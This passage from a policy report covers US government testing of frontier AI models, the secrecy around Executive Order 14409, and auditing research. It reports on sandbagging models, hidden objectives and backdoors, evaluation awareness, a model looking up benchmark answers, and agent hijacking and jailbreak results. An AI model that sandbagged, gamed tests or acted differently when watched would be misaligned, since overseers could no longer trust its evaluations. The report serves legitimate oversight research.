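The 2025 results do not show whether CAISI has the weights either, because the testers could have obtained those results without them. They needed unprotected models, early prototypes, classifier scores and documents, all of which a developer can supply while keeping the weights on its own servers. Nothing on the public record shows that CAISI has a copy, though a government might want one for the reasons given earlier, such as checking that the developer has not swapped the version under test.

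### Executive Order 14409, section by section

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order has five sections. Like other executive orders, it instructs federal agencies, and it places no duty on AI developers.

Section 1 sets out a policy of working with industry and rejects "overly burdensome regulation", while acknowledging that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. Section 2, on defence, gives agencies 30 or 60 days to strengthen federal computer systems, speed up the hiring of security specialists and form a clearinghouse under the Treasury, where government and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including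 powerful AI models where appropriate.

Section 3 contains the testing scheme, which the agencies had to design within 60 days. The agencies first build a classified benchmarking process to measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold. A developer may then ask the government whether a model still in development reaches that threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Finally, the government and the developer together choose the partners who will get the model early.

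The early release is meant to give defenders a head start. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the grid's operator would want to patch them before everyone else has the model. Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it gave Mythos to selected partners first.

The 30 days end when a developer releases a model to partners, not to the public. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government's window could open on 1 September at the earliest. A full 30 days would be slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, but the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within its terms. The order also sets no interval between the release to partners and the public release.

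The order's scheme covers only cyber capabilities. A model with mediocre hacking skills would fall outside the definition even if it gave excellent help with a biological weapon. CAISI's agreements have no such limit, and the TRAINS agencies also cover biology, chemistry and nuclear matters. The order is also vague about how the agencies would decide whether a model is covered. They can hardly measure a model's hacking skills without running it, yet the passage on access concerns models that already count as covered. The order does not mention weights or versions with safeguards off, only "access" with protection for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

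The director of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is responsible for the threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST, has a consulting role in designing the scheme, but the order does not name CAISI.

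Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing AI models. The clause prevents officials from using section 3 as a basis for licensing, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers they hold under other laws. Later in June the administration made Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5 without relying on this scheme. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such action might affect companies' willingness to cooperate with the voluntary process.

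Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Section 5 contains general provisions that make the order subject to available funds and give nobody a right to enforce it in court.

The research service says the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would create a target for attackers. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

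CISA may not be ready for its share of the work. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. A White House official said that they had met the deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). An official also told CBS News that the framework was final but described none of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had disclosed neither the metrics nor the date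 when companies would start using the framework.

On 4 August officials told a handful of invited companies that the administration would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later in the month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). A firm is unlikely to volunteer for a review whose terms it has not seen, so withholding the framework from companies that were not at the meeting may reduce the number of models the voluntary scheme reaches.

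The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no published criteria for trusted partners. The framework exists and some developers know its terms, but there is no public evidence that any model has gone through it.

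### The dispute over secrecy

CAISI's own public assessments of models, which had included an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, stopped even earlier. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing them while agencies carried out the new order. The Journal's article, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally, and that the White House had also told it to remove its May announcement of the three new agreements.

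Later events support the story. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters in June that the details of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. On 30 June Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter in which the senator raised the reported ban with Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Officials had reportedly tied the pause in publication to carrying out the order. The agencies finished the framework in August, the month of the order's main deadline, but CAISI had still not resumed publication by November.

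The White House did not reply when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, and the Journal's sources cited only general national security concerns. There are still good reasons to classify the test questions, and perhaps the threshold. Detailed cyber tests may reveal which weaknesses the government considers most serious and which techniques its own hackers know. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, and a developer that knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it.

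The reasons for keeping sensitive tests secret are weaker when applied to the whole framework. An attacker learns little from knowing how a company applies for a review, how long the agencies keep a model or what qualifies a hospital as a trusted partner. UK AISI has published the number of attempts, the success rates and the main limits of its cyber ranges without revealing enough to help a model solve them. The US government could publish similar details while keeping its most sensitive tests secret.

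Critics disagree about what the secrecy will lead to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The licensing clause counts against his claim on paper, but the distinction between voluntary review and licensing is less clear in practice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and a company that expects officials to hold up a launch may treat a voluntary review as compulsory. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center has nearly the opposite worry. He told the Associated Press that leaving developers to police themselves, with no clear role for government testing, weakens independent checks, and that officials should explain such decisions in public.

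In a paper published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. The order clearly has the director set the threshold but does not specify who applies it to each model. The natural reading seems to be that the same office does both, in which case Liu's objection holds.

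Liu proposes two changes. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These non-profit bodies, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work for government under long-term contracts and have the secure buildings and cleared staff that classified tests require. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

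The proposal leaves the benchmarks classified, so the usual arguments for secrecy don't count against it. The centres also take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on the government, many of them on the department that contains the NSA, so they would be better placed to notice a technical mistake than to resist political pressure. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. Time may be the harder constraint, since the whole window lasts at most 30 days.

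### CAISI's money, staff and leaders

The US is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but spends far less than the UK on its civilian testing body, CAISI. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer reports a smaller gap, with UK AISI having almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two articles may have counted different years or funding sources.

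If Transformer's comparison used UK AISI's figure of more than 100 technical staff, CAISI would have roughly 30 people, though this is an inference and not an official head count. An office of that size can borrow experts from the TRAINS agencies, but it would struggle to spend five months building a single test, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House asked the center's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he took the job. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Journal. The director's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

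Some officials complained to the Journal that the executive order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Transformer describes CAISI as sidelined but not under threat, and says it played only a peripheral part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. CAISI continued testing and later checked Fable 5's repaired safeguards. OpenAI has defended CAISI and called for it to have more money and responsibility. That support is useful evidence that CAISI's tests are competent, because a company gains little from a bad tester. It is weaker evidence that CAISI is independent, because OpenAI has reason to prefer a familiar partner that cannot compel it.

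Observers are divided over the request that CAISI officials report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen at once, but regular publication would make such interference easier to detect, because outsiders could compare CAISI's results with those of other testers.

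### Who tests first

In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI worked with the same two companies in the same months, and Anthropic gave both government bodies access to its classifiers. In September 2026, the London newspaper City AM reported a request that US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The executive order does not require this or mention allied governments, and it leaves open whether a foreign institute could count as a trusted partner.

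The order of testing matters because the time before a launch is short. If US agencies took a full 30 days and the developer then released the model quickly, UK AISI might find a serious flaw too late to fix before release. UK AISI did keep some early access after the reported request. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November, just before release, though this does not show whether a US agency had tested it first.

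The US government has some grounds for wanting priority. The developers are American companies, and its agencies may hold secret information that they will not share even with an ally. Testing in sequence, unlike testing in parallel, could also let the second institute check whether the developer had fixed what the first one found. This would require the US agencies or the developer to tell UK AISI about the flaw, and the developer to leave enough time for another round of testing.

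## Experiments on what access to a model's internals adds

UK AISI and CAISI got nearly all their published results by sending queries to models, often to versions with the safeguards off. Those results cannot show what the testers missed, because nobody has a full list of the flaws in a commercial model. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a flaw themselves. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a second group, which does not know what the flaw is, tries to find it. Researchers call the exercise an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. If the auditors have different tools in different rounds, comparing the rounds gives some idea of how much each kind of access helps.

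### Four tools for finding a hidden flaw

An auditor who has the training data can search it for examples that would teach a model the flaw. A language model rates how worrying each document looks, and people read the highest-rated ones. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried this rating method on the data for open models they had secretly trained to favour one politician. The ratings picked out planted examples even when these were only about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely as their share shrank. Audits limited to querying the same models found nothing until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and little even then.

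Lamerton and Roger rated random samples of 100 conversations. If a share *f* of the data is bad, a random sample of *n* documents has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of including at least one bad document. With 3 per cent bad data and a sample of 100, that chance is about 95 per cent. But a flaw may need far less bad data. They cite earlier work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. In a hypothetical collection of 100 million documents, a random sample of 100 would include one of those 250 about once in 4,000 tries, so the auditor would have to screen the whole collection.

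A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a known pattern in a model's activations. The auditor first runs the model on text where the right label is known, for example once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, and records the activations each time. The classifier then learns a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, that separate the two sets. For any new activations *h*, it gives:

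score = *w* · *h* + *b*

A high score means the activations resemble those recorded during lying. The auditor can run the model on real test questions and see whether the scores rise above those for ordinary conversation.

With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor need not decide in advance what to look for. Activations are long lists of numbers in which many concepts overlap. The autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites the list *h* as a much longer list of features, *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from those features. A common version of the training minimises:

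‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

Here *ĥ* is the rebuilt list, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The auditor collects the passages on which a feature is most active and gives the feature a label such as "hedging", usually with a language model's help. The label is a guess at what the feature represents.

The fourth tool, fine-tuning, can draw out a hidden ability. The auditor tests a model, trains it briefly on one or a few correct answers, and tests it again. A single worked problem cannot teach a model chemistry, so a large jump in the score suggests that the model already had the ability and was not using it.

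| Tool | What the auditor needs | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Search of training data | The data, but no access to the model | No |
| Linear probe | Readings of activations | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large number of activation readings, and computing power | No |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model, directly or through an interface | Yes |

### A planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access tried to identify the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. One method was to look at which sparse autoencoder features became active, as *The Model Organism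 Lottery* (2026) describes.

Lamerton and Roger note that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. But the same experiment introduced a cleverer query, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret in its answers may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

The game showed that auditors can find a concealed objective. It is weaker evidence of each tool's value, because only four teams took part and they differed in skill as well as access. It also did not test how well auditors could avoid false alarms about models without a concealed objective that were made to look suspicious.

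### UK AISI's sandbagging game

UK AISI ran its own game with the research group FAR.AI and a researcher at Anthropic, and made false alarms a central part of the test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Each sandbagger had a password that restored its full performance, so the red team could prove that the ability was still there. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers and the tests they underperformed on.

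The red team trained one sandbagger, Cedar, to imitate a real but much weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its "password" was a change in the indentation of the tool descriptions. To mislead the auditors further, the red team gave some of the models harmless oddities. Oak and Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Baobab and Maple were not sandbaggers, and neither was Yew, which was the weaker model padded to look bigger.

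The blue team had the weights of all five models from the start but was not allowed to train the models until the second phase. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations. The second phase added 80 person-hours. The team's judgement of a model counted as correct if it assigned a sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging, or an innocent model no more than 50 per cent.

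| Model | Truth | Belief that it sandbagged, phase one | Belief, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average.

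Much of the evidence that misled the blue team came from querying the models. The team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that a sandbagging model would improve more than one that was not sandbagging. Cedar improved less than Yew, and the team declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. An AI tool for reading transcripts flagged Baobab partly because its score on one test, 49.9 per cent, was suspiciously close to half.

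The probes worked better. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and no other model's scores rose as consistently. But double negatives also triggered the probes, which made the results for Baobab and Oak unclear, and Maple looked deceptive because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations. The team couldn't tell which high scores reflected real deception, so it gave the probes little weight and didn't act on the good evidence it had against Cedar.

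The team changed its mind after fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer from a stronger model, which sharply improved Cedar's results on several tests. Oak escaped detection because the team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other subjects had no such effect, so an auditor has to train on the kind of task where the model underperforms. For a test of weapons knowledge, that means training the model on correct answers to dangerous questions.

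Fine-tuning caused false alarms too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it. At tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100 per cent because their opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the winning game from the example.

After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models and found active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, which looks like evidence of sandbagging. But on the same tests, the original, honest model's most active feature was labelled as relating to refusing unethical requests, though the model had refused nothing. The researchers could not agree on whether the tool would have helped the blue team.

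Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. Removal may be enough for a capability test, because the tester can train every model on a few correct answers and report the higher score, without deciding whether the model deliberately underperformed at first. A government that wants to know whether a model or its developer deceived it still needs detection, and the game's results on detection were not encouraging.

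One blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that works out for itself when to underperform. However, a model that has to reason about sandbagging may reveal it in its written reasoning, and the password-locked models did not need to reason about it.

### Automated auditors did best with queries

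Human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and a preference for Russia's interests, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

With an ordinary chat interface, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another language model to write many fragments of text, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. This requires more control over the input than a normal customer has, but no access to the model's internals.

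Tools that read or altered activations helped the agent only on some models. They raised its average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made it slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession. Sometimes the agent failed to use good evidence from a tool. For one model that habitually cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about programming competitions, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles.

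A more capable agent might do better with the same readings. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that current tools for reading internals have so far given auditing agents no clear gains. The agent in AuditBench was also told that every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark did not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

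### When a model recognises the test

Nobody had to plant evaluation awareness in commercial models. It weakens query-only tests because the tester sees how the model behaves when it knows it is being watched. Take an invented model that breaks a rule in 2 per cent of real tasks but in only 0.1 per cent of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the tester will measure:

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

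That is about a quarter of the true rate.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes three ways researchers measure evaluation awareness. They can ask the model whether a conversation was a test, but its answer does not show whether it had noticed at the time. They can have another model search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This is the measure developers usually report in system cards, their published accounts of a model's tests, but it misses anything the model does not write down. Researchers can also read the model's activations.

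Models' written remarks about being tested have alone become a problem. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra made far more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a trade news site. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge one frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model mentioned being tested so often.

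A model that stopped making such remarks would not necessarily be easier to test. OpenAI says in its system card for Astra that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra in a test to underperform without being caught, it could do so. This does not show that Astra deliberately underperforms without such instructions. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading what a model writes.

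Activations can reveal some of what the transcript leaves out. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internals of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card, gives a test-awareness rate of about 29 per cent for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, using a measure based on internals. A tester with such readings could set aside the tests that the model recognised and look at the rest. In the invented example above, the unrecognised tests would give the true rate of 2 per cent. This works only if the two groups of tests are otherwise alike.

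The tester can also change the model's activations as it runs, a method called steering. The tester records the model's average activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, then subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction, *v*. The tester then repeats the test, replacing the activations *h* with *h* − α*v*, where α sets the size of the change. If the model now behaves worse, the first result was too favourable.

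Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments that suppressed evaluation awareness. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary that quotes the card. Steering made Mythos Preview more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking, and the model still misbehaved less often than two older Claude models did without steering. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and no government has published a comparable experiment.

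Such readings have their own weaknesses. Tests often share a layout, so a probe that seems to detect awareness may be detecting the layout. The size and even the direction of steering's effects have varied between models, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) presents evidence that models can detect changes to their activations. Steering may also produce misbehaviour that was not there before. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have. Internals can therefore show that a model distinguishes tests from real use, and suggest how much this matters, but they cannot show how the model will behave in real use.

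### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Later experiments support that conclusion more strongly than they support some of the reasons given for it. Queries failed to expose Cedar or the secret loyalties, but fine-tuning exposed Cedar and the training data revealed the loyalties. Activation readings pointed to the correct answer in AISI's game but persuaded no one, and they added little in AuditBench.

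Casper and colleagues argue that access to internals can help show that a fault is absent, which queries cannot do. For example, they say, if no classifier could tell a user's politics from a model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter users by matching their politics than any number of clean answers. The argument is sound in principle. In AISI's game, though, the blue team had the weights and still could not clear Baobab or Yew, partly because the rules barred the team from working out which original model each one came from.

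The case for black-box audits is that they work on any kind of model and carry less risk for the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and adds that the results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice. Evaluation awareness has since undermined that last point, because a model that can detect a test may answer differently than it would for a customer.

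A more serious objection to these experiments is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers compared 33 model organisms with the models they had started from. The activations revealed the subject of the extra training even on unrelated text, and an agent that could read them did much better than one limited to queries. The researchers warned that the traces were artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many subjects and aims. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that success at reading a planted behaviour varied greatly with the training method, even when the behaviour was equally strong. *How to train your model organism* (2026) points out that crude training can also damage a model's general abilities, making it a worse stand-in for a commercial product. According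 to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it remains unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours also finds natural ones.

This objection casts doubt on the successes of tools that read internals, but also on the failures of queries. Cedar's designers set out to defeat queries, and a flaw that arises by accident may be less well hidden. Neither the 58 per cent in AuditBench nor the one out of five in AISI's first phase is an estimate of how often auditors would catch a real flaw.

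Governments' results also support testing through queries. Their testers produced the jailbreaks, the hijacking of ChatGPT Agent and the simulated supply-chain attacks by giving a system inputs and watching what it did, sometimes with the help of classifier scores and internal documents. These results are a good reason not to delay testing until a government has deeper access, but they are weak evidence that deeper access would find nothing more, because the published tests hardly tried it.

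The right to fine-tune is probably the most useful addition for a government. Fine-tuning had the clearest success in AISI's game, it suits the capability tests that governments already run, and a developer can offer it without revealing any internals. Access to training data would come next if a government fears a planted loyalty or backdoor. The main reason to read activations is to check for evaluation awareness, since the alternatives are to trust what the model writes or to build tests it cannot distinguish from real use.

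### Deep access without handing over the weights

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let auditors work on a model that stays on the developer's servers. The most flexible is to give them full access to the model in a secure room on the developer's premises. Nuclear inspectors also work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. On-site work takes a lot of staff time, so a body as small as CAISI would struggle to keep teams at several companies at once.

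With a remote interface, auditors work from their own offices and send programs to run on the model. In one version, they first develop their test on a mock model and mock data, then submit it to run on the real ones. The difficulty is deciding which results the auditors may receive. A layer of a network multiplies its input *h* by a table of weights *W* to give *y* = *Wh*. If *h* contains *n* numbers, an auditor who sees both *h* and *y* for *n* independent inputs can solve for *W* exactly. Even when *n* is 8,000, a few long documents could supply enough pairs of *h* and *y*. An interface that ran a probe on the server and returned only its score would reveal far less about the weights, but the auditor could not then examine the activations behind a puzzling result. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over auditors' requests.

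In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement to research this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on other people's confidential data. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), they will study ways to evaluate AI systems when the models, the data or the test questions must stay secret. The work will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or obtaining a copy, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains. Keeping both sides' material secret would suit a government with classified questions and a developer with valuable weights. The announcement describes planned research and does not say that CAISI has tested a frontier model this way.

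Secure hardware could let a government test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. The processor keeps the model encrypted in memory and produces a signed record of the program and weights it has loaded. The developer could load its weights and the government its questions, and both could check the record before the test began. Both would have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors.

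| Arrangement | Main risk of theft | What the tester must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the developer's premises | A visitor carries out secrets | That the model in the room is the one customers use |
| Remote interface | The tester rebuilds weights from the results | That the developer ran the test faithfully on the right model |
| Secure hardware | An attacker breaks the chip's protection | The chip's design and its signed record |
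| The government's own copy | A thief steals it from the government | That the copy matches the product |

How much independence a government needs from the developer depends on what it is worried about. If it is looking for an accidental flaw, a remote interface that allows fine-tuning is probably enough, because the developer wants to find the flaw too. The developer would see the training examples, but for most subjects that does little harm. The case for secure hardware or a government copy of the model is stronger when the questions are classified or the government suspects the developer. Taylor and colleagues warn that a bad actor could train a model to defeat dangerous-capability tests, and a developer willing to do that could also rig the interface.

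However, if someone stole a copy of a model like GPT-6 Astra, they could use its hacking capabilities indefinitely, because nobody could recall the copy. For now, the risk of giving a tester a full copy seems justified only when there is strong suspicion of the developer or when no other arrangement can keep the tests secret. The European Union, which has the legal power to request weights, would face the same choice. A tester can hold a full copy of a downloadable model without adding to the risk of theft.

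## Open-weight models: the US evaluation of DeepSeek

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can test the model without anyone's permission. Officials can download the weights, run the model on their own machines, read its activations and train it further. The US tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way in 2025, after the Trump administration directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate frontier models from China.

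CAISI published its results on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using the developers' services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private, but it could be true of gpt-oss, which is open-weight like DeepSeek's models.

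### The results of September 2025

The best US model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on US frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Ticong reports that in one of these attacks, R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for US models.

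With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models, though only in a small share of answers. Ticong reports that V3.1 followed such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the US models.

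### Was the comparison fair?

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI, however, called them preliminary, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Part of the American lead came from comparing DeepSeek with the best closed models. CAISI later published scores for the same models alongside its test of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which allow a comparison between open models.

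| Benchmark (per cent solved) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (capture the flag) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

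V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's full list, losing only on the two hacking tests. It also scored slightly higher than Opus 4 in science and clearly higher in mathematics. DeepSeek trailed the frontier models, but an organisation that wanted to run a model on its own machines might still have had good reason to choose V3.1.

The angriest criticism came from Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored models, whose *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford objects that CAISI left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, used private benchmarks that nobody can reproduce, and never tested American models for American bias. He also accuses CAISI of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to China, and running the downloaded weights, which doesn't send data anywhere.

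He is right about political bias. A test that counts only Chinese official narratives can show that DeepSeek's models repeat them, but it can't rank models by political neutrality. His complaint about open models is weaker, since CAISI included the open-weight gpt-oss. Still, NIST's headline figures for hijacking and jailbreaks don't separate open from closed US models, so they can't show how much of the gap between DeepSeek and US models comes from openness and how much from DeepSeek's training.

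Private benchmarks are easier to defend than Hartford allows, because developers can train on public ones. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model was about level with two-month-old US models according to DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, which included unpublished tasks. CAISI says it chose the benchmarks before seeing any results. Outsiders still have to take the private scores on trust, but in this case those scores corrected an overly favourable estimate.

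Cheating may also have made the comparison unfair. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 looked up Cybench answers online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so three looked-up answers could account for at most 7.5 of the 33.5 percentage points by which GPT-5 led V3.1.

Testing the downloaded weights also does not show how DeepSeek's own service behaves, since a host can add filters and a system prompt. CAISI has since warned that tests of hosted versions may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The hosted version of V4 Pro, at least, was no safer in practice. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that it refused every direct harmful request, but simple jailbreaks succeeded in at least 98 per cent of attempts. Testing the weights also cannot show what DeepSeek does with its app users' data.

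The evaluation was also soon out of date, because DeepSeek released V3.2 the week the results came out (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, 2025).

### Chinese open models in 2026

CAISI ranks models with a method from school testing that estimates a model's ability, θ, and a task's difficulty, δ, together. The chance that the model solves the task is:

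P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

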